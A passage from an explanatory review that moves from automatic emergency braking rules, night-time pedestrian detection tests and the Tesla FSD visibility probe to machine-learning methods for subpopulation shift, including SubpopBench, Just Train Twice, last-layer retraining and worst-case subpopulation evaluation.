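Regulators can change this by changing the test. Congress ordered a requirement for automatic braking in 2021, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) issued the final rule, Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard 127, in May 2024 (NHTSA, *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles*, 2024). Under the rule, new cars would have to detect pedestrians in darkness as well as daylight.

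That goes well beyond the industry's voluntary commitment, which IIHS's *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026) describes. Twenty carmakers have now equipped nearly all their US vehicles up to 10,000 pounds with AEB. To count, a system only has to warn the driver in time and slow the car by either 10 mph in one of two low-speed tests or 5 mph in both. Knowing that a new car has AEB therefore gives little indication of whether it will brake for a pedestrian at night.

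On November 24, 2026, NHTSA proposed moving major carmakers' deadline for meeting its automatic emergency braking mandate from September 2029 to September 2031. NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years* says that preliminary tests of 2025 models found problems at high speed and in low light. The agency's head, Jonathan Morrison, said the technology "has not progressed as much as expected".

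Cathy Chase, president of Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, called the delay unnecessary and dangerous. In *Statement on NHTSA Decision to Extend Compliance Deadline for AEB Rule*, Chase (2026) points out that the 2024 rule already gave carmakers more than five years, and that 90% of new cars have some form of AEB. She also finds the delay hard to reconcile with the government's efforts to deploy self-driving cars faster, since they use automatic braking too.

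The track results support part of each case. The Camry and the Forester show that cars already on sale can stop for a pedestrian on an unlit road at 25 mph. But *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars* (Perez, 2026) reports that the rule covers braking for pedestrians at up to 45 mph. At 1 g, stopping from 45 mph takes about 21 metres, more than three times the distance from 25 mph, so the car has to recognise the person much earlier, and a perfect score in AAA's test doesn't show that it can.

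Chase's 90% figure is weaker evidence because it counts any form of AEB. A better argument for keeping the deadline is that carmakers respond to tests. In 2019, IIHS made a good daytime pedestrian rating a condition of its safety awards. Only one in five vehicles it tested at the time earned the top grade, but two years later nearly half of the systems did, according to IIHS's *Pedestrian crash avoidance systems cut crashes — but not in the dark* (2022).

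NHTSA is also asking for data on unnecessary braking. A carmaker could catch more pedestrians at night by letting the system act on weaker evidence, but the car would brake unnecessarily more often and risk being hit from behind. Toxicity filters involve the same trade-off, between missed abuse and false alarms.

### Automated driving in poor visibility

NHTSA has been investigating since October 2024 how Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) performs when its cameras have poor visibility. The agency lists nine crashes, one of them fatal. Despite its name, FSD is a driver assistance system, and the driver has to be ready to take over. It is supposed to detect when reduced visibility has degraded its performance and warn the driver in time.

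In March 2026, the agency upgraded the inquiry to an engineering analysis, which now covers 3.2 million vehicles, according to Reuters' *US agency upgrades probe into 3.2 million Tesla vehicles over self-driving crashes*. Tesla has updated the software that detects poor visibility, and concluded from its own analysis that the update might have made a difference in three of the crashes. In July, NHTSA asked the company for more information.

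The inquiry is only indirect evidence about dark roads. It concerns fog, sun glare and airborne dust (*Feds Question Using Tesla FSD in Fog or Sun Glare*), and sun glare is a daytime problem. We also can't calculate a crash rate from the nine crashes without knowing the distance driven with FSD in the same conditions.

The same difficulty affects any comparison of self-driving cars by day and by night. Suppose 40% of a fleet's crashes happen at night. If the fleet drives 20% of its miles at night, its night crash rate per mile is about 2.7 times its day rate. If it drives 60% of its miles at night, the night rate is less than half the day rate. Human drivers also crash at different rates by day and by night, so a fair comparison needs their record on the same streets under the same light.

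Cicchino's use of rear-end strikes to estimate exposure may not solve this for self-driving cars. If they brake more abruptly or more often than human drivers, other vehicles may hit them from behind more often for the same distance driven.

A good overall record can also hide a lack of experience on unlit roads. A robotaxi service that operates only in a well-lit city might drive half its miles at night but almost none without street lighting. If it then expanded to rural areas, its night-time record from the city would be weak evidence of its safety there.

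### Sensors, headlights or training data

Carmakers do not publish the makeup of their training data, so outsiders can't tell how many night scenes, or how many people in reflective clothing, a braking system learned from. Outside testers can change the lighting, the clothing and the speed, but not the training data, so they can't separate the effects of sensors, headlights and skewed data.

The amount of light affects how well automatic emergency braking works. Kidd, Riexinger and colleagues (2024), in *Pedestrian automatic emergency braking responses to a stationary or crossing adult mannequin*, analysed 5,894 IIHS test runs with 212 vehicles. They estimate that the average system can brake in time at closing speeds up to 67 km/h (42 mph) by day and at night with high beams, but only up to 49 km/h (30 mph) at night with low beams.

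These limits are probably too optimistic, because the analysis excluded runs in which the car did not brake automatically. The Accord's complete failures with pedestrians in reflective clothing would not have counted. The result also doesn't show that the training data were adequate. High beams put more light on the pedestrian, but they also make a night image look more like a daytime one, which would help a detector that had learned mostly from daytime images.

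Some of the differences between cars come from their sensors. In 2022, IIHS tested eight small SUVs in the dark, including a Volkswagen Taos that relied on radar alone. Radar doesn't need light, and the Taos did about as well at night as by day, although it was the worst of the eight by day. The two best at night combined a camera with radar, but three others with the same combination did no better than the two that used only cameras.

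Headlight quality did not explain the differences either. The Toyota C-HR did best with low beams even when fitted with headlights that IIHS rated poor, while the two worst cars had headlights rated good. Software may matter a great deal, but eight vehicles are too few to rule out other explanations, and the cars' software differs in more than its training data.

The results with reflective strips are the strongest hint of a gap in the training data. The strips make a pedestrian brighter, so a lack of light can't be the whole problem, and a detector trained on few people wearing them might not recognise the wearer as a person. But a strong reflection could also overwhelm a camera and hide the person's outline. In *A case study of nighttime pedestrian automatic emergency braking performance*, Kidd and Spivey (2024) leave both possibilities open, writing that the hardware may be insufficient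 or the detection algorithms "too brittle".

A carmaker could find out by keeping the car's cameras, radar and headlights the same and retraining its detector with more night scenes and more reflective clothing. On BDD100K, adding night images to the training data closed only about a third of the gap between day and night performance. Outsiders could run a rougher test on the same car before and after a software update. If the car began to brake for the reflective strips, its sensors must already have been good enough, but the improvement could have come from new training data or from another software change.

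## SubpopBench: twenty training methods on twelve datasets

In *Change is Hard*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) trained more than 10,000 models to see which training methods help the groups where a model performs worst. Their comparison, SubpopBench, covers 20 methods and 12 datasets.

### Four types of shift

Yang and colleagues sort shifts by what is uneven in the training data.

| Type | What is uneven | Example |
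|---|---|---|
| Spurious correlation | An attribute mostly goes with one label | Cats are mostly indoors and dogs mostly outdoors (MetaShift) |
| Attribute imbalance | Some values of an attribute are rare, whatever the label | Few chest X-rays come from some combinations of race and sex (MIMIC-CXR) |
| Class imbalance | Some labels are rare | About one hospital patient in ten dies, and the model has to predict which ones from clinical notes (MIMICNotes) |
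| Attribute generalisation | Some values never occur in training | A model learns a class of animal from some of its subclasses and then meets others (Living17) |

Attribute generalisation is really domain generalisation, and Living17 comes from BREEDS.

The other types can be compared in a single formula. Let $x_c$ be the core features of an input (the bird) and $a$ its attribute (the background). By Bayes' rule,

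$$P(y\mid x)=\frac{P(x_c\mid y)}{P(x_c)}\cdot\frac{P(a\mid y,x_c)}{P(a\mid x_c)}\cdot P(y)$$

A spurious correlation distorts the factor that contains $a$, and class imbalance distorts $P(y)$. In Waterbirds, both make a model more likely to mislabel a waterbird on land. Landbirds are 3.3 times as common as waterbirds in the training set, and a land background is about 19 times as common among landbirds as among waterbirds. A model that has learned both facts will label a waterbird on land correctly only if the evidence from the bird's appearance favours "waterbird" by more than 62 to 1.

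Few datasets link attribute and label as strongly as Waterbirds. *Change is Hard* measures this link by normalised mutual information, which is 0 if the two are unrelated and 1 if each determines the other. It is 0.67 for Waterbirds, 0.11 for CelebA and 0.02 for the toxic comments, so a training method that does well on Waterbirds may have much less to correct elsewhere.

### Which shifts the methods improved

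Some of the 20 methods put extra weight on weak groups, as group DRO does. Others correct for rare classes, blend pairs of training examples, or look for features that predict the label equally well in every group. Yang and colleagues tried 16 random combinations of settings for each method on each dataset, then reran the best combination three times. Most of the image models were ResNet-50s, and most of the text models were BERTs.

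The main SubpopBench results come from models trained and chosen without group labels. Methods that need groups use the classes instead, so "group DRO" in the next table minimizes the loss on the worst class.

| Worst-group accuracy | Waterbirds | CelebA | CheXpert (X-rays) | MIMIC-CXR (X-rays) | Living17 | Average of 12 datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 69.1 | 57.6 | 41.7 | 68.6 | 27.7 | 59.9 |
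| Just Train Twice | 71.2 | 48.3 | 60.4 | 64.9 | 28.3 | 60.1 |
| Sampling classes equally | 70.0 | 74.1 | 74.3 | 67.5 | 31.4 | 64.3 |
| Group DRO | 73.1 | 68.3 | 74.7 | 67.4 | 31.1 | 64.5 |
| Last-layer retraining | 89.0 | 73.7 | 75.8 | 67.1 | 26.3 | 66.2 |

Last-layer retraining has the highest average, 6.3 points above standard training. That lead comes entirely from four datasets: Waterbirds, CelebA, and the X-ray collections CheXpert and CXRMultisite. On the other eight, it averages 0.6 points below standard training.

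Yang and colleagues conclude that current methods help with spurious correlations and class imbalance, do little for attribute imbalance and do nothing for attribute generalisation. In a further experiment that suggests why, they balanced the training data for only one part of the network at a time and compared worst-group accuracy with that of standard training.

| Part trained on balanced data | Spurious correlation | Attribute imbalance | Class imbalance | Attribute generalisation |
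|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier layers | −0.3 | +1.1 | −0.2 | −0.4 |
| Last layer | +8.1 | 0.0 | +11.9 | −0.4 |

Balancing the last layer changes how much weight a model gives to features it already has, but it can't add features that the model never learned because a group was rare or missing.

Small differences between methods mean little here. Every class in Living17 has the same number of images, so sampling classes equally should change almost nothing, yet it scored 3.7 points above standard training.

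Pretraining sometimes mattered more than the training method. With standard training and the same type of network, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 49.4% after pretraining on 1.2 million labelled photographs, 69.9% after 14 million and 82.7% after 3.6 billion Instagram pictures. On CheXpert it rose only from 40.4% to 52.5%, perhaps because everyday photographs have little in common with X-rays. More pretraining data did not always help, since a network pretrained on 2.3 billion captioned images scored 45.2% on Waterbirds.

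### Just Train Twice

Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, describe a method (JTT) that needs no group labels for the training data. They train an ordinary model for a limited number of passes and collect the set $S$ of training examples that it misclassifies. They then train a new model on all the data, counting each example in $S$ $\lambda$ times:

$$\min_\theta\;\lambda\sum_{i\in S}\ell\big(f_\theta(x_i),y_i\big)+\sum_{i\notin S}\ell\big(f_\theta(x_i),y_i\big)$$

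The initial model has to stop early, because a network that fits every training image makes no mistakes and leaves $S$ empty.

On Waterbirds, $S$ contained 49 of the 56 waterbirds on land. Waterbirds on land made up 19% of $S$ but only 1.2% of the training data. More than half of $S$ was waterbirds on water, where the background suggests the correct label. Liu and colleagues suggest that the initial model misclassified these because waterbirds are the rarer class.

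Removing those images from $S$ lowered worst-group accuracy from 86.7% to 80.7%, while swapping every image in $S$ for another from the same group lowered it only to 86.0%. JTT therefore seems to work by changing the group proportions, and part of its effect is ordinary class balancing.

Across four datasets, JTT closed an average of 75% of the gap in worst-group accuracy between standard training and group DRO. The share ranged from 48% on MultiNLI to 95% on the toxic comments dataset, where balancing the labels alone does about as well.

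Later comparisons found a much smaller benefit from JTT. In tests by Youbi Idrissi and colleagues, it averaged 74.1% on the worst group, compared with 73.5% for standard training. In SubpopBench, even with group labels for tuning, JTT scored 74.3% on Waterbirds, 12 points below the original result. *Change is Hard* also gives two different scores, 51.0% and 69.6%, for JTT with BERT on the toxic comments without group labels. The method appears to be very sensitive to its settings.

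### Last-layer retraining

The method Kirichenko used on Waterbirds replaces only the last layer of an ordinary model. The earlier layers stay frozen and turn each example in a small, group-balanced part of the validation data into a list of features. A logistic regression fitted to these lists becomes the new last layer. Its L1 penalty pushes many weights to exactly zero, so the regression can drop features that don't help. Kirichenko fits the regression on ten random balanced subsets and averages the weights.

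The table gives average accuracy first and worst-group accuracy second. The figures for JTT and group DRO come from Liu and colleagues.

| Dataset | Standard training | JTT | Last-layer retraining | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 98.1 / 74.9 | 93.3 / 86.7 | 94.2 / 92.9 | 93.5 / 91.4 |
| CelebA | 95.3 / 46.9 | 88.0 / 81.1 | 91.3 / 88.3 | 92.9 / 88.9 |
| MultiNLI | 82.8 / 65.9 | 78.6 / 72.6 | 82.1 / 74.7 | 81.4 / 77.7 |
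| Toxic comments | 92.1 / 55.6 | 91.1 / 69.3 | 87.2 / 70.1 | 88.9 / 69.9 |
| Use of group labels | None | Tuning | Tuning and fitting the last layer | Tuning and all training |

The method can only work if the frozen layers contain the right features. To check this, Kirichenko tested a conventionally trained network on images of birds on plain grey backgrounds. Its worst-group accuracy was 93.7%, compared with 73.8% on ordinary test images and close to the 94.7% of a network trained on balanced data. The network had therefore learned to recognise the birds, even though the backgrounds lowered its accuracy on ordinary images.

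This doesn't always hold. Kirichenko also trained networks on pictures that paired an easy digit with a photograph of a car or truck. When the digit always agreed with the label, the frozen layers held too little information about the vehicle for a new last layer to classify it well. Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024), in *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations*, point out that networks can discard useful features before the last layer. They retrained the classifier on features from every layer and reported significant gains on several benchmarks.

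The 89.0% for Waterbirds in SubpopBench supposedly required no group labels, but balancing the classes in the Waterbirds validation set also balances the groups, because each class is evenly split between backgrounds. A similar method that retrains the last layer on class-balanced *training* images, where most backgrounds match the bird, scored 76.3%.

### Simple balancing

Sampling the classes equally needs no group labels in training and no second model. In the comparison by Youbi Idrissi and colleagues, it averaged 76.2% accuracy on the worst group, 2.1 points more than JTT. Group DRO averaged 80.5%, 1.7 points more than discarding examples until the groups were equal in size. But discarding examples took only 5 minutes per pass through the data, compared with 39 for group DRO and 74 for JTT.

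Group DRO's lead comes from MultiNLI, where it scored 78.0% and no other method exceeded 69.6%. On the other three datasets, discarding data was 0.9 points better on average. Only 7% of the sentence pairs in MultiNLI contain one of the misleading negation words, and making all six groups the same size leaves 9,126 of 206,175 pairs. Youbi Idrissi and colleagues suspect that the loss of data outweighs the benefit of balancing when the misleading feature is this uncommon.

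Discarding examples to equalise only the class sizes is riskier. It scored 51.2% on the toxic comments, ten points below standard training, possibly because random deletion can remove most of an already small group.

### Choosing a model without group labels

Researchers usually train many versions of a model with different settings and keep the one that does best on validation data. If they judge by average accuracy, they tend to choose weakly regularised models trained for a long time, which often fail on rare groups. Choosing JTT models this way reduced worst-group accuracy from 86.7% to 62.5% on Waterbirds and from 81.1% to 40.6% on CelebA.

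JTT therefore still needs group labels for tuning, but not many. Liu and colleagues got 86.9% on Waterbirds when they tuned JTT on 119 labelled validation images, and 76.0% with half as many.

Yang and colleagues propose choosing models by worst-class accuracy, the accuracy on the class the model handles least well. This requires only the ordinary labels. They compared 14 selection criteria with an ideal choice that uses the test groups themselves. Across the 12 datasets, models chosen by worst-class accuracy averaged 2.4 points lower in worst-group accuracy than the ideal choice, while those chosen by average accuracy averaged 10.2 points lower.

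Choosing a model by worst-class accuracy works only if the weak group is a large enough part of its class. Suppose one model recognises 98% of waterbirds on water and 60% on land, and a second recognises 95% and 85%. If half the waterbirds in the validation set are on land, the first model scores 79% on waterbirds and the second 90%. If only 5% are on land, the first scores higher, with 96.1% against 94.5%. The results fit this explanation. Choosing by worst-class accuracy lost 0.8 points on Waterbirds, whose validation set is balanced, and 5.0 on CelebA, where men are a small part of the blond class.

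### The cost to other measures

The methods that help the worst group usually lower average accuracy. JTT lowered it by an average of 4.2 points over four datasets. Last-layer retraining lowered it by between 0.7 points (on MultiNLI) and 4.9 points (on the toxic comments).

Yang and colleagues also found that models with higher worst-group accuracy tended to have lower worst-class precision, which is the precision for whichever class scores lowest. This can happen, for example, in a hypothetical screening test where 200 of 10,000 X-rays show a disease.

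| Invented model | Diseased patients found | Healthy patients flagged | Average accuracy | Worst-class accuracy | Precision for disease |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| E | 50% | 0.5% | 98.5% | 50% | 67% |
| F | 85% | 15% | 85% | 85% | 10% |

Model F has far better worst-class accuracy, but nine in ten of the patients it flags are healthy. A hospital might still prefer it if a second test is cheap and a missed case is dangerous.

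Calibration, the match between a model's confidence and how often it is right, can conflict with worst-group accuracy too. Choosing the best-calibrated model lowered worst-group accuracy by 17.9 points, more than any other selection criterion did. SubpopBench also covers only one attribute at a time, and *Change is Hard* acknowledges that making a model rely less on one misleading feature can make it rely more on another.

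### Groups that nobody has named

All these scores depend on someone having listed the groups. Li, Namkoong and Xia (2024), in *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations*, instead choose a minimum size and look for the worst subpopulation at least that large. Let $Z$ be a set of recorded attributes, such as place and time, and let $\mu(z)$ be the model's expected loss when $Z=z$. For a minimum share $\alpha$ of the data, they define

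$$W_\alpha=\sup_{Q\in\mathcal Q_\alpha}\mathbb E_{Z\sim Q}\big[\mu(Z)\big]$$

where $\mathcal Q_\alpha$ contains every subpopulation that makes up at least a share $\alpha$. The answer is the average of $\mu(Z)$ over the worst $\alpha$ of the data.

| Invented driving scenes | Share | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| City, day | 50% | 3% |
| City, night | 20% | 8% |
| Country, day | 22% | 5% |
| Country, night | 8% | 40% |

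The overall error rate is 7.4%. A team that checked night and country scenes separately would find error rates of 17.1% for night scenes and 14.3% for country scenes. The worst 20% of the data, which consists of all the country night scenes and some of the city ones, has an error rate of 20.8%.

The team can also start from an acceptable error rate and calculate the smallest share that guarantees it. For an error rate of up to 20%, that share is about 21%, so any subpopulation defined by place and time that is at least this large meets the standard.

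A test set shows whether the model was right on each example, but not the expected loss $\mu(Z)$. Sorting the scenes by observed error would put all the mistakes together, so the worst 7.4% would have an error rate of 100%. Li and colleagues therefore train a second model on part of the test data to predict the loss from $Z$. They apply it to the rest of the data, average the loss over the worst share, and correct for the second model's errors.

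One study tested models that predict the right dose of warfarin, a blood thinner, for 4,788 patients. On the worst 5% of patients, the loss was up to six times the average. A simple linear model did about as well as more complex ones at every group size tested.

The measure helped to choose a model for satellite images. Four classifiers were 59% to 61% accurate on images from before 2014. A network called DenseNet IRM had the lowest average loss, but a model based on CLIP, which had learned from captioned images, did best on the worst subpopulations. On images from 2016–2018, the CLIP model was 56% accurate and the others 51% to 53%. In Africa, the weakest region, it was 38% accurate and the others 31% to 33%. This is encouraging, but it is a single comparison of four models.

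The method can't find a weakness that has no trace in $Z$. If nobody recorded whether pedestrians wore reflective clothing, a braking system's failures on those who did could stay hidden among its other errors.

Training directly on the highest-loss examples works less well than measuring them. Liu and colleagues tested CVaR DRO, which trains this way, and its worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 75.9%, compared with 86.7% for JTT. The set of high-loss examples kept changing during training and at times included as few as 20% of the waterbirds on land.

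*ProME*, from August 2026, infers groups differently, by comparing each example's features with the average features of each class. It measures how much closer the example is to its own class's average than to the other's. Examples closer to the wrong class are likely to have a misleading background. ProME splits the training data at the median of this measure and trains the network to do equally well on both halves. It then retrains the last layer of several saved versions of the network on group-labelled validation data and keeps the best version.

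Its worst-group accuracy averaged 87.0% across Waterbirds, CelebA and the toxic comments, compared with 83.9% for the best earlier method with the same access to group labels. On the comments alone it scored 78.7%, well above the usual 70% or so. The earlier scores come from other papers with different set-ups, so the size of the lead is uncertain.

A controlled test also suggests that retraining the last layer accounts for much of the improvement. Before retraining, splitting the data with the network's own features gave 78.9%, and splitting it with the features of a separate, fixed network gave 69.0%. After retraining, the scores were 90.3% and 90.6%, respectively.

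### Which data to collect next

Collecting more data may help where these methods don't. Pan and colleagues showed theoretically that many unequal mixtures of groups do about as well as equal numbers in every group. For example, a dataset could have equal numbers of landbirds and waterbirds, with 80% of each on land, because the background then doesn't help predict the type of bird.

Pan and colleagues use their theory to advise on which data to collect. The gradient of their accuracy formula shows which small change in the proportions would raise adjusted accuracy fastest. A team can make that change, recalculate the gradient and repeat.

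They trained models on 343 mixtures of each of four datasets, and many unequal mixtures matched or beat the equal one. They then changed three starting mixtures by adding and removing data. Following the gradient raised adjusted accuracy faster than moving towards equal groups. But they had chosen those three because the theory predicted a large difference, so the typical advantage is probably smaller.

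The gradient can also guide resampling when no new data are available. On a version of Waterbirds with 9,000 images, repeating images until the groups were equal gave a worst-group accuracy of 36.6%, compared with 37.6% without resampling. Repeating them to match the proportions suggested by the gradient gave 54.1%. When images were discarded instead, the gradient's proportions gave 84.8%, only slightly better than the 83.7% for equal groups. One of the published figures for discarding must be wrong, because the average accuracy over groups for the equal mixture is listed as 77.7%, which is lower than its worst-group accuracy.

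Pan and colleagues also used unequal group proportions in the small sets for four last-layer retraining methods. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds and CelebA stayed about the same or improved, so unequal proportions could help when examples of the rarest group are hard to find. However, their calculations become much harder as the number of attributes grows, and most of their experiments involve only four groups.
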